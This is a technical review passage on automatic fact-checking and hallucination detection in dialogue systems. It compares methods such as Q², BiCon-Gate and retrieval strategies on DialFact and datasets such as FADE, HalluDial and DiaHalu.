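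In another example, the label may be wrong. A speaker says the origins of the Japanese language lie in prehistoric times, when many cultures spoke to one another. According to the evidence, little is known about the language's prehistory or when it first appeared in Japan. The annotators chose Refuted, and Gupta and colleagues present the case as a failure of reasoning because every checker got it wrong. But four of the six checkers answered NEI, which is arguably the better verdict, because a lack of knowledge about the language's prehistory does not contradict the speaker's claim.

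### Checking a reply by asking questions

A checker could avoid the Grohl error by testing each fact in a reply separately and ignoring the opinions. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, proposed a way to do this with automatically written questions. In one of their examples, the reply says that coffee "is very acidic", but the source calls it slightly acidic. Q² works as follows:

1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "coffee".
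2. A version of T5 writes a question that the marked phrase should answer, in this case "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model answers the question using only the reply. If its answer differs from the marked phrase, Q² discards the question as faulty. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", since these probably concern opinions.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source, or reports that the source has no answer. The source does not mention anything very acidic, so here it finds none.
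5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. If the wording differs, an entailment model compares the answers, which allows "LA" to match "Los Angeles". Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result scores the word overlap between the answers.
6. The average over all the questions is the reply's score.

If no question survives step 3, Q² falls back on an entailment model that compares the whole reply with the source.

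The questions also show where a reply went wrong. One system generated the claim that giant pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species" from a source that described the panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species". For a question about what pandas are reliant on, Q² extracted "vulnerable species" from the reply but "conservation" from the source. A checker based on word overlap could easily have accepted the reply because it reuses the source's words.

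Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 replies from two systems trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, half of them consistent with their source. Q² classified 77.3% of the replies correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model alone. It flagged 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also wrongly flagged 32.1% of the consistent ones.

Some false alarms came from opinions that the filter missed. One system replied that purple was its favorite color and that purple lies between red and blue. The second statement matched the source. But Q² also generated the question "What is purple?", and the reply's answer, "my favorite color", did not match the source's. The filter looks for "my" in the question, but here the word appeared only in the answer.

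Ordinary chat is probably harder for Q² than this test. The annotators skipped consistent replies that were only small talk, and Q² had no usable question for about 6% to 8% of the replies they selected, compared with about 20% in a random sample. Pronouns cause some of these failures, because a question about what "he" won cannot be answered from a source that gives only a name.

### DialFact as a yes-or-no test

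Q² gives a score rather than one of DialFact's three verdicts. *TRUE* compared Q² with other methods on its own yes-or-no version of DialFact, which has 8,689 claims from the validation set, 38.5% of them Supported. It rated each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the percent chance that a random Supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

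| Method | How it scores a claim | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Q², SummaC and ANLI together | Average of the three scores | 90.4 |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 86.1 |
| SummaC | Entailment, one sentence at a time | 84.1 |
| CTC | Word-by-word detection of unsupported content | 83.5 |
| ANLI | Entailment, the whole claim at once | 77.7 |
| Word overlap | Words shared with the evidence | 72.3 |
| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings | 64.2 |
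| FactCC | A classifier trained on summaries altered by rules | 55.3 |

This version of Q² used much larger models than the original. SummaC and ANLI did better than Q² on several other datasets, and the three methods' averages over nine datasets were within a point of one another, so Q²'s lead on DialFact does not make it the best checker in general.

Its treatment of opinions probably helped. *TRUE* examined 62 dialogue replies that at least one of the three methods had misjudged, and traced 10 of the errors to personal statements. One reply said accurately that cognitive behavioral therapy might help in some cases, then added that the speaker was going to try it. SummaC and ANLI both rejected the reply, probably because of the addition.

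Like Aug-WoW, FactCC was trained on text that a program had altered, but its examples were news summaries, and it scored barely above chance on DialFact. Automatically altered text may be useful for training only when the original text resembles what the model will later judge.

Combining the three best-performing methods from the main comparison worked better than using any one of them, because the methods often made different mistakes. All three could still miss the same error. For example, they all accepted a reply that called "philately" a French word, although the source described it as the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. Q² is prone to this kind of error because it averages over questions. If five answers match and one does not, the reply scores 0.83, even though a single false detail makes a DialFact claim Refuted.

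### Scores since 2022

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports much higher scores on the same 8,689 claims. Its largest model, which has eight billion parameters and is based on IBM's Granite 3.0 language model, reached an AUC of 94.6. The seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached 93.1. The Granite model ranked 5.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13.9% for Q².

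Models may have little room left to improve. *TRUE* found a 10% error rate in a sample of labels from across its datasets. If 10% of DialFact's labels in each category were wrong at random, even a perfect checker would have an AUC of only about 90. The Granite model's higher score suggests that DialFact's yes-or-no labels have a lower error rate than that sample, or that checkers make some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

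The yes-or-no task leaves out personal remarks and the difference between Refuted and NEI, two of the harder parts of DialFact. A brief search found no results from 2025 or 2026 for large language models on the full three-verdict task with gold evidence. The closest result is from Park and Zubiaga's 2026 study, in which a ready-made entailment model got 62.7% of the original claims right. Chen and colleagues tested large language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT, but on statements from two other dialogue datasets.

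Aug-WoW's 69.2% therefore best shows what a small model could do in 2021, but it is a poor guide to how well current models would perform. Anyone testing newer models would also have to consider whether their training data included the answers, because DialFact's claims and labels have been public for years.

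## How well models find the evidence for a claim made in conversation

Outside a test, a checker has to find the evidence itself. Aug-WoW judged 69.2% of DialFact's test claims correctly with gold evidence. When Gupta and colleagues gave it the evidence that their best search system had found, its accuracy fell to 51.6%, which removed about half of its lead over guessing.

The first step is to search for Wikipedia pages. Researchers score this step by document recall, which is roughly how often the search returns the page that contains the gold evidence.

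### Searching with the earlier turns

Gupta and colleagues compared two ways to find pages, trying each with the claim alone and with the claim joined to the two turns before it. One looks up the words of the claim in Wikipedia and returns the pages that match. The other is dense retrieval, which Shuster and colleagues' systems also used. It compares vectors, so it can find a passage that shares few words with the claim.

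| Search method | Recall, claim alone | Recall, claim and last two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia word search | 60.8% | 75.0% |
| Dense retrieval | 44.7% | 58.8% |

Including the earlier turns of the conversation added about 14 points to both methods' scores, because those turns can identify who a claim is about. For example, the words in the claim that "he" was born in Tupelo and moved to Memphis at 13 match pages about the two cities, but the evidence is on the page about Elvis Presley, whose name appears only earlier in the conversation.

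Adding earlier turns of a conversation to a search query can make the results worse. *MTRAG* (2025) found this in conversations where a user asks a series of questions about a collection of documents. This often happened because the search kept returning the same passages. Searching with the last question alone worked better, and having a language model rewrite that question so that it made sense by itself worked better still. For example, after a question about the head of Apple, "its address?" became a question about the address of Apple. With this rewriting, one dense retrieval method found 37% of the relevant passages in its top five results, compared with 30% without it.

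The two results probably differ because partners in *Wizard of Wikipedia* tend to stay on one topic, while an *MTRAG* conversation draws on about 17 different passages. Earlier turns in *Wizard of Wikipedia* therefore usually point to the right page, but in *MTRAG*, searching with the words of an old question often returns a passage that is no longer needed.

A search can also use both the original turn and its rewrite. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition based on *MTRAG*, joined the user's last turn to a version rewritten by GPT-5.2. The combined query retrieved better than either version alone, which suggests that a rewrite can lose useful words as well as add them.

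### What casual wording does to a search

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of casual wording separately from the effect of missing names. They had a model rewrite FEVER's claims as casual conversation and kept each claim's original evidence and verdict.

The researchers trained BART to turn Wikipedia sentences into wizard replies, then used it to generate more than 400 candidates for each claim. Filters removed near-copies, candidates that had lost the claim's names, and candidates that an entailment model classified as having changed the meaning. Only about 6% passed, and the researchers kept up to three per claim that were hardest to tell apart from real wizard replies. For example, the FEVER claim that *Kung Fu Panda* was released in theaters in 2006 became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

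The table shows results for their strongest checker, which uses CorefBERT.

| Source of evidence | Recall, FEVER wording | Recall, casual wording | Accuracy, FEVER wording | Accuracy, casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | – | – | 77.5% | 67.7% |
| Wikipedia word search | 90.0% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Dense retrieval | 84.0% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |

The word search lost almost 18 points of recall because it searched for filler words too. The pages it returned most often included "It", "You", the band Yes and the novel *There There*. Dense retrieval lost only about four points, and none of its ten most frequent pages matched a filler word.

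Casual wording lowered the accuracy of the verdicts by 12.9 points with the word search and by 9.8 points with gold evidence, which required no search. Most of the loss would therefore have remained even if the search had been perfect. This suggests that document retrieval is not the weakest spot in the system, although Kim and colleagues call it that.

Rewriting the claims may have caused some of that loss. When people judged samples of 100 claims, they agreed with the label for 96% of the FEVER claims but only 82% of the casual ones, so some rewrites had evidently changed the meaning. However, annotators hand-picked the Supported and Refuted claims in the test set, which should have removed many of the faulty rewrites.

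Dense retrieval found evidence for casual claims better than word search did in Kim and colleagues' study, but it did worse than word search in DialFact. Kim and colleagues trained their retriever on casual claims, so it could learn to ignore filler such as "yeah" and "you know". DialFact has no training set of its own, which may explain part of the difference.

### Searching for each turn separately

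Joining the earlier turns to the claim gives the search one long query, in which the earlier turns can drown out the claim. Chamoun and colleagues instead searched for the claim and each earlier turn separately and pooled the results:

D = f(c, k) ∪ f(u₁, 1) ∪ … ∪ f(uₙ₋₁, 1)

Here f(c, k) is the set of the k best pages for the claim c, and f(u₁, 1) is the best page for the first turn. When k is 10, the claim contributes up to ten pages and each earlier turn contributes one. All four searches in this table use the retrieval model GENRE.

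| What the system searches for | Document recall |
|---|---|
| Claim alone | 56.9% |
| Claim with its pronouns replaced by names | 67.0% |
| Claim joined to the last two turns | 76.5% |
| Claim and each earlier turn, separately | 81.9% |

Returning more pages automatically raises recall, so Chamoun and colleagues also tested their method with only five pages for the claim. It then returned 7.8 pages on average and still reached 80.1% recall, while the other methods returned at least ten pages.

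The search may still return several plausible pages. In an example from Chamoun and colleagues, a claim gives the birth year of "Paul", and the search returns pages for both Paul McCartney and Pope Paul I. Sentences about either man's birth match the claim equally well, but the conversation is about McCartney, so his page ranks first and the pope's ranks sixth. Chamoun and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression model to score each sentence by its similarity to the claim, its page's similarity to the claim, and its page's rank.

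Their last change removes small talk before the verdict. A program splits the turn into sentences, compares each with the retrieved evidence and keeps only the closest match. This should help with turns such as the one about Dave Grohl, where an opinion about his group misled several checkers. But a turn can contain two factual sentences, and if the program discards the false one, the checker cannot detect the error. Chamoun and colleagues also found that the method does not help with claims phrased as questions.

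### What improved the verdicts

Chamoun and colleagues tested these changes on a checker trained on FEVER and on versions of it with more training. In the table, "Better search" covers both the separate searches and the new sentence scores.

| Checker | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on DialFact |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FEVER | 79.8% | 50.8% |
| Also trained on VitaminC | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| FEVER and VitaminC, with better search and small talk removed | 77.0% | 60.7% |
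| FEVER, VitaminC and DialFact data | 64.9% | 62.0% |
| FEVER, VitaminC and DialFact data, with better search | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Aug-WoW | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| Aug-WoW, with better search | 61.0% | 54.4% |

The best DialFact score, 63.63%, is 12 points above Aug-WoW's, mostly because the best checker is a stronger model with different training. It was still nine points ahead when both used the new evidence from the better search. That evidence raised Aug-WoW's score by less than three points and the best checker's by less than two. Training on VitaminC, which is not a conversational dataset, added seven points by itself.

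The checker that scored highest on DialFact had been trained for conversation, and it scored almost 15 points lower on FEVER's stand-alone claims than the version trained only on FEVER. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through later training. The general checker with adapted inputs came within three points of the best DialFact score and beat the conversation-trained checker by 12 points on FEVER, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to check both kinds of claim.

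It is unclear which DialFact data these checkers were trained on. Chamoun and colleagues mention a "DialFact training set", but Gupta and colleagues released only the human-labelled validation and test sets and the machine-labelled examples used to train Aug-WoW. Chamoun and colleagues probably used the machine-labelled examples, since they say they followed Gupta and colleagues' approach and report other tests on the validation set. If they used the validation set for training instead, the comparison between their best checker and Aug-WoW would be unfair, because their checker would have been trained on human-labelled claims made in the same way as the test claims.

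### Replacing pronouns

Another approach is to rewrite the claim so that it can be understood without the rest of the conversation. Chamoun and colleagues tried three programs for this. One replaced pronouns with names from the conversation, another also filled in omitted words, and a third made the style more formal. They left all three out of their main system because the results were worse.

| Claim | Document recall | Accuracy with retrieved evidence | Accuracy with gold evidence |
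|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 44.1% | 58.7% |
| Pronouns replaced | 67.0% | 42.7% | 58.6% |
| Omitted words filled in too | 59.6% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| Formal style | 55.0% | 41.8% | 55.8% |

Replacing pronouns with names raised recall by ten points but lowered accuracy by more than one point. Chamoun and colleagues attribute the drop to cases where the program chose the wrong name.

*BiCon-Gate*, by Park and Zubiaga, tries to keep the benefit by rejecting bad replacements. It works as follows:

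1. A program expands contractions, adds missing punctuation and corrects capital letters.
2. A second program finds each pronoun in the claim and lists up to ten phrases from the conversation that it might refer to.
3. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, picks one, which replaces the pronoun.
4. A gate scores the rewritten claim. If the score is below a threshold, the system goes back to the original claim.

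The gate uses an entailment model to compare the rewritten claim with the original claim and its conversation, in both directions. Its score is

s = 0.4e + 0.2m + 0.4(1 − c)

where e is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, c is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and m is the similarity of the original and rewritten claims as vectors. Taking the lower entailment and the higher contradiction means that a problem in either direction reduces the score.

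Suppose a conversation mentions both Elvis and his manager, Colonel Tom Parker, before the claim that "he" was born in Tupelo. If the system replaces "he" with "Elvis", the entailment probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.70, the contradiction probabilities 0.05 and 0.10, and the similarity 0.95 (all probabilities and similarities here are invented). The score is then 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.83, which passes the threshold of 0.70 that Park and Zubiaga use for verdicts. If the system tries "Colonel Parker" instead, the values used in the score might be 0.10 for entailment, 0.60 for contradiction and 0.90 for similarity. The score is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.38, so the system keeps "he".

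Park and Zubiaga report scores that show the gate is imperfect. A rewrite that replaced "it" with "the show" in a claim about *The Walking Dead* scored 0.76, which passes the threshold, but the change adds nothing that would help a search. A rewrite of a claim about "Heartbreak Hotel" scored only 0.54 even though it merely added capital letters and quotation marks, so a low score does not always mean that the meaning has changed.

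Park and Zubiaga produced that second rewrite by asking Qwen2.5, a larger language model, to make all the corrections in one go. With gold evidence, its rewrites lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 58.3%. The gate rejected more than 99% of these rewrites.

### From better search to worse verdicts

Park and Zubiaga tested search alone, verdicts with gold evidence, and the two steps together. Their search first ranks passages of about 100 words or word parts by the words they share with the query, then narrows the list with dense retrieval. A final model reads the claim with each of the ten remaining passages and keeps one. The recall column in this table covers only factual claims and shows how often the chosen passage came from the right page.

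| Claim | Recall, one passage | Accuracy, gold evidence | Accuracy, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.51% | 62.67% | 34.85% |
| Pronouns replaced | 55.53% | 63.15% | 34.10% |
| Pronouns replaced if the gate accepts | 55.58% | 63.77% | 35.54% |

Replacing every pronoun improved the search by two points and the verdicts with gold evidence by half a point, but it made the full system slightly worse. With the gate, the full system scored 0.69 points higher than it did on the original claims, which is about 80 more correct verdicts out of 11,809.

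One reason for the loss is that the rewritten claim is both the search query and the statement the checker judges, so a wrong name harms both steps. If "he" becomes "Colonel Parker", the search is likely to find Parker's page, which gives his birthplace as the Netherlands, and the checker may then mark a true claim about Elvis as Refuted. Gold evidence about Elvis would at least show the checker that the claim and the evidence concern different people. Average recall can still rise because most replacements are correct.

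This explanation fits the results, but Park and Zubiaga did not test it directly, which they could have done by searching with the rewritten claim and judging the original one. Chamoun and colleagues came close to this test by running separate searches that use the conversation to find pages without changing the claim. These searches improved both recall and accuracy.

A correct rewrite can also make evidence harder to find if it adds too much. *Molecular Facts* (2024) argues that a rewritten claim should identify its subject unambiguously while adding as little as possible, because the evidence must also support the additions. For example, "Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo" needs only a source for his birthplace, but "Elvis Presley, who recorded 'Heartbreak Hotel', was born in Tupelo" also needs evidence of the recording, which a sentence about his birth may not mention.

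Researchers can miss these problems if they measure only retrieval. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) reports that rewriting sentences from longer documents to stand alone improved retrieval for 17 of the 21 sentences changed, but this does not show that the verdicts improved. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes judging a rewrite by its effect on the verdict, because finding evidence is only a step towards reaching one. Chamoun and colleagues' pronoun replacement failed by that standard, although it raised recall by ten points.

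*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar gap in question answering, where models received the details of a question over several turns and searched as they went. In one comparison, the models found more of the evidence this way than when they received the whole question at once, but they were worse at putting it together. The combined recall of their searches was 74.8% rather than 70.7%, but their answers scored 9.9 points lower.

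### Why the full system barely beats a constant answer

Park and Zubiaga's full system scored 34.85% with the original claims and 35.54% with the gate. Answering NEI every time would score 33.3%, and the system came close to doing that. Its F1 was 49.4 on NEI claims, where always answering NEI would give 50.0, but only 2.5 on Supported claims and 16.0 on Refuted ones.

The checker is likely to answer "not enough information" (NEI) because it sees only one passage, which may be too little for claims with several pieces of evidence. A passage also counts as correct for recall if it comes from the right page, even if the decisive sentence is elsewhere on that page. NEI is the reasonable verdict when the passage does not settle the claim.

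The checker is also an off-the-shelf entailment model with no training on DialFact. By default it reads the claim together with the two previous turns, which lowers its accuracy even with gold evidence, from 65.3% to 62.7% on the original claims. Aug-WoW, which was trained on conversations, gained about one percentage point from the same context.

Park and Zubiaga kept the search and the checker fixed to isolate the effect of rewriting, not to build the most accurate system. Their system and Chamoun and colleagues' earlier one use different checkers, searches and amounts of evidence, so Park and Zubiaga's lower result (35.54%, compared with 63.63%) is not evidence that the field got worse. Comparing results within each paper is much safer than comparing them between papers.

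### Search with a newer model

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a recent language model with nine billion parameters on 293 stand-alone claims from FEVER, a harder version of FEVER, and AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The model first searched small collections of evidence that annotators had selected, with only about 50 passages for each FEVER dataset. When it searched the full sources instead, which for FEVER meant about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

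Aug-WoW lost 17.6 points on DialFact when it had to rely on retrieved evidence, and Park and Zubiaga's checker lost 27.8. The claims and systems differ too much for an exact comparison. But Pavlíček and colleagues' claims came with no conversation, so pronouns and small talk cannot be the only reason that relying on retrieved evidence lowers scores on DialFact. Finding a few sentences among millions is hard even when the claim is clearly worded.

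The system also made mistakes when the search succeeded. With the small collections, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered NEI for 34 claims that should have been Supported or Refuted, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of the 33, the model itself answered NEI. In the other 18, the model reached a verdict, but it was changed to NEI by automatic rules that check whether the verdict matches the model's own reading of the evidence.

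A better search could not have prevented the error on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday honours them and correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules changed the verdict to NEI because no passage supported the claim.

Pavlíček and colleagues also let the model search repeatedly, for example by identifying what was still missing or choosing its own search tools. With the small collections, this took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain. With the full sources, the extra searches changed what the model read, but none of the methods recovered the lost accuracy. A search agent also showed no clear benefit on 714 further Wikipedia claims. All of these tests used the same nine-billion-parameter model, and a larger one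 might use the extra searches better.

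## Datasets that sort dialogue errors into kinds

Some datasets label the kind of error as well as its presence, because different errors need different fixes. A developer who sees only the label Refuted knows that the reply is wrong, but not what to change. If the reply names the wrong person, the system can look up the right one. If it adds something the source doesn't mention, deleting the addition is enough. If it contradicts an earlier turn, the system needs to reread the conversation, and a better source would not help.

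Researchers get the errors for these datasets in three ways. Some plant errors in existing replies, as Gupta and colleagues did for many of DialFact's claims. Some prompt a model to write false replies, and others collect the errors that models make without being asked to.

### Eight ways to name the wrong director

*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) introduced FADE, a dataset about wrong names in dialogue. It builds on OpenDialKG, in which pairs of crowdworkers chat about films, music, sport and books while one of them sees facts from a knowledge graph, such as that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*.

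If a user asks who directed the film, the correct answer is Nolan, and in each of FADE's eight categories something else replaces Nolan in the response. The "nearby graph" means the entities directly linked to the one in question.

| Category | What replaces the right name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Something similar from outside the nearby graph | Steven Spielberg |
| Extrinsic-hard | Something dissimilar of the same type, also from outside | Joe Biden |
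| Extrinsic-grouped | Something of a related type, also from outside | Warner Bros. |
| Intrinsic-soft | Something closely related from the nearby graph | *The Dark Knight Rises* |
| Intrinsic-hard | Something distantly related from the nearby graph | United States of America |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Something from the nearby graph that has already come up in the conversation | *Batman Begins* |
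| History-corrupted extrinsic | An extrinsic error that follows wrong names in earlier turns | Warner Bros., after a turn that confused the film with *Spider-Man* |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | An intrinsic error that follows wrong names in earlier turns | *The Dark Knight*, after a turn that confused it with its sequel |

These labels record where the wrong name came from. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, naming Spielberg would be an intrinsic error because the graph lists a different director, but FADE labels it extrinsic because Spielberg is not in the nearby part of the graph.

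The distinction is still useful for repairing errors. A system could prevent most extrinsic errors by using only names from the nearby graph. This restriction would not prevent intrinsic errors, where the name is in the graph and only its role is wrong.

### Which of these errors GPT-2 made

To find out how common each kind is, Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and generated 200 replies with each of four methods of choosing words. Two crowdworkers judged each reply. The researchers rejected 21% of the crowdworkers' work for poor quality, and the rest had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74.

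On average, 27.5% of GPT-2's replies contained an error: 22.4% had extrinsic errors and 5.1% had intrinsic ones. The most common kind was the extrinsic-soft error, a plausible mistake such as naming Spielberg, which made up 45% of the total. The overall rate is far below the 81% that the 2022 audit found for GPT-2 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, probably because FADE counts misplaced names but not invented opinions and experiences.

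The ratings also support the idea that choosing words at random increases hallucination, which Shuster and colleagues had inferred only from word overlap. About 21% of replies contained errors with the two methods that look for the most probable words, compared with 32% and 37% with nucleus sampling.

### How to plant a wrong name

GPT-2's 800 replies were too few to train a detector, so Das and colleagues altered human replies by program. To plant an extrinsic error, the program works as follows:

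1. It finds a name in the reply and identifies its type, such as person or organization.
2. It searches a collection of short documents, each listing the graph's facts about one entity of that type. The queries are the facts about the original name.
3. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard score for keyword searches. The best match supplies a soft error and the worst match a hard one. For a grouped error, the program searches entities of a related type.
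4. It skips any name that is already in the conversation or directly linked to the original.

For intrinsic errors, the program chooses from the facts in the nearby graph. It scores each candidate fact t against the original fact q:

Score(q, t) = β × cos(q, t) + (1 − β) × BM25(q, t)

Here cos(q, t) is the similarity between the vectors for the two facts, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that similarity. The program uses the highest-scoring candidate for a soft error and the lowest-scoring one for a hard error. For history-corrupted errors, it also swaps names in at least half of the last few turns.

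Depending on the category, the program altered between 8,534 and 22,858 of OpenDialKG's 77,430 replies. Das and colleagues then mixed the categories in several proportions. One mixture, called "observed", uses the proportions they had found in GPT-2's replies. The name is misleading because the program inserted the errors, but *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes the mixture as human-verified labels on GPT-2's replies.

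Small detectors trained on FADE did worst on extrinsic-soft errors, the most common kind. Their best F1 was 74.8 on these and between 87 and 91 on the other seven categories. F1 was also lower on the observed mixture (77.7) than on one in which half the replies contained errors (88.2). The AUC, which does not depend on how common errors are, was almost the same for both (85.4 and 86.5), so most of the difference in F1 comes from the observed mixture's smaller share of errors, which lowers precision. Das and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the many extrinsic-soft errors.

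Planting errors also assumes that the original reply was sound. OpenDialKG's workers could ignore the graph and just chat, so some of the unaltered replies probably contain unsupported claims too. Lewis and colleagues had people recheck 227 turns from FADE and three other datasets. These checkers disagreed with the original label on 26.4% of the turns, usually because they found an unsupported statement in a turn labelled as sound.

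### Errors written on request

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write false replies, which can change any part of a reply rather than just a name, and then filtered the results. According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), it contains 35,000 examples, of which 30,000 were made automatically for three tasks. One task is knowledge-grounded dialogue, and *aiXamine* (2025) reports that this part is based on OpenDialKG. It has 10,000 hallucinated replies and 10,000 sound ones.

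*HaluEval* acknowledges that the quality of these replies depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. Lewis and colleagues excluded the dataset from their tests because its evidence was inconsistently formatted and its guidelines did not clearly separate opinions from facts.

In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared errors that models were prompted to make with errors that occurred naturally. They took conversations from FaithDial and used the existing intrinsic and extrinsic categories, which they renamed "factuality" and "faithfulness" respectively. The new names are confusing because both kinds of error are judged against the source.

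HalluDial has 146,856 replies to 18,357 turns:

- **Natural:** 91,785 replies from five language models that had instructions to stay within the source. GPT-4 labelled 21,706 of them (24%) as hallucinated.
- **Prompted:** 36,714 replies that GPT-4 wrote to be false or unverifiable, half of each kind.
- **Sound:** 18,357 replies from FaithDial, for comparison with the prompted ones.

Prompted errors can be blatant. In one conversation, the Chicago area has more than four million employees and an output of over $561 billion, according to the source. In GPT-4's false reply, the area is "quite small, actually" and has about a million employees.

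Luo and colleagues tested existing models and HalluJudge, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they trained on part of HalluDial. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated replies.

| Detector | Natural errors | Prompted errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 72.2 | 80.5 |
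| HalluJudge | 58.6 | 98.1 |

All four did better on prompted errors, and HalluJudge's two scores were almost 40 points apart. Luo and colleagues suggest that HalluJudge is too small to handle natural errors well. In the prompted part of the test, GPT-4 wrote every hallucinated reply, while the sound replies came from FaithDial's human editors, so a detector could do very well by recognizing GPT-4's style. This is another likely reason for HalluJudge's near-perfect score there.

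Some of the apparent mistakes on natural errors may be due to wrong labels. GPT-4 made those labels with a reference reply and worked examples in its prompt. When the same version judged the replies again without the reference or examples, it matched the original labels only 82% of the time.

Even so, HalluJudge's accuracy and recall imply that it caught only about 18% of the natural hallucinations. Luo and colleagues used it to estimate how often models hallucinate, and concluded that most seldom do. For the five models that supplied the natural replies, HalluJudge's rates average 6%, a quarter of the 24% that GPT-4 had found. The rates are probably low mainly because HalluJudge misses so many hallucinations.

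### Labels for whole conversations

*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which comes from a different group than *FineDialFact*, labels entire conversations. The team had two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other for six to ten rounds, then edited the simulated user's turns where they sounded unnatural. The 1,103 conversations cover general knowledge (371), tasks such as booking travel (210), small talk (263) and maths problems (259).

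DiaHalu has five categories. The examples here are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-factual | Conflicts with facts about the world | Elvis Presley was born in Memphis |
| Incoherence | Conflicts with the conversation or with itself | A hotel has no parking, two turns after the system reserved a space there |
| Irrelevance | Departs from the topic or misunderstands the question | The history of a station, when the user asked for train times |
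| Over-reliance | Accepts a false or unanswerable premise | "In 1971", when the user asked what year Elvis won the Nobel Prize |
| Reasoning error | Any error in a maths conversation | 12 boxes of 8 make 86 |

The general-knowledge conversations have no supplied text, so "non-factual" means untrue rather than unfaithful to a source. The annotators found at least one error in 43.2% of conversations, ranging from 35.7% for tasks to 50.2% for maths. The researchers generated about 4,000 conversations and removed many, partly to balance those with and without errors, so these percentages are not natural error rates.

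With a plain prompt, every model tested had a lower F1 than the 60.3 that flagging every conversation would score. GPT-4 came closest, at 50.1. It was usually right when it flagged a conversation (75% precision) but found only 38% of the faulty ones.

When GPT-4 also had to name the kind of error, its F1 was 55.7 for reasoning errors, 29.4 for non-factual content, 25.0 for incoherence and about 5 each for irrelevance and over-reliance. Reasoning errors are easier to classify because every error in a maths conversation has that label, so a model can infer the category from the topic.

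### Checking DiaHalu with a database

Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, returned to DiaHalu's 210 task conversations in September 2026. Instead of asking a model for a verdict straight away, they use its ability to write SQL, a language for querying databases:

1. The model turns the conversation into a small database of, for example, hotels, prices and times.
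2. It picks out the claims that need checking and writes a query for each.
3. It compares the results with its own first judgement and gives a final verdict.

The method raised F1 from 43.4 to 58.2 for GPT-4 and from 53.5 to 58.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both final scores are modestly above the 52.6 that flagging everything would score. Without the database, Gemini had flagged almost everything, with 97% recall and 37% precision.

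A database of facts made from the conversation raised GPT-4's F1 for over-reliance from 0 to 40, but its F1 for irrelevance stayed at 0. This makes sense, because a table of facts cannot show that a reply misses the point of a question. It also cannot show whether a hotel exists, only whether the system's statements about the hotel agree with each other.

### Where the categories overlap

The Nobel Prize answer fits two of DiaHalu's categories because it accepts a false premise and states something false about the world. Incoherence and irrelevance also overlap, since DiaHalu's guidelines list "contextually inappropriate responses" under incoherence and misread questions under irrelevance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some categories are hard to tell apart in borderline cases.

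They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, which seems to contradict this but probably overstates how well people would agree if they worked alone. The annotators first discussed about 50 examples from each domain with experts and refined the definitions, then discussed and corrected later disagreements. The researchers appear to have calculated kappa after those corrections.

FADE's categories overlap by design, since a history-corrupted error is also an extrinsic or intrinsic one. The instructions defined both history-corrupted categories as "any type of intrinsic hallucination" combined with a corrupted history, so workers could tell the two apart only from the examples.

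Even HalluDial's two categories, contradictory and unverifiable, can be hard to separate. According to one source, people surveyed in Europe and the US most often associate purple with royalty and magic. In GPT-4's prompted reply, people surveyed in Asia and Africa favour green. HalluDial labels this a contradiction, but people on different continents could give different answers, so the reply could equally count as unverifiable. Dziri and colleagues had merged the same two categories in BEGIN for this reason.

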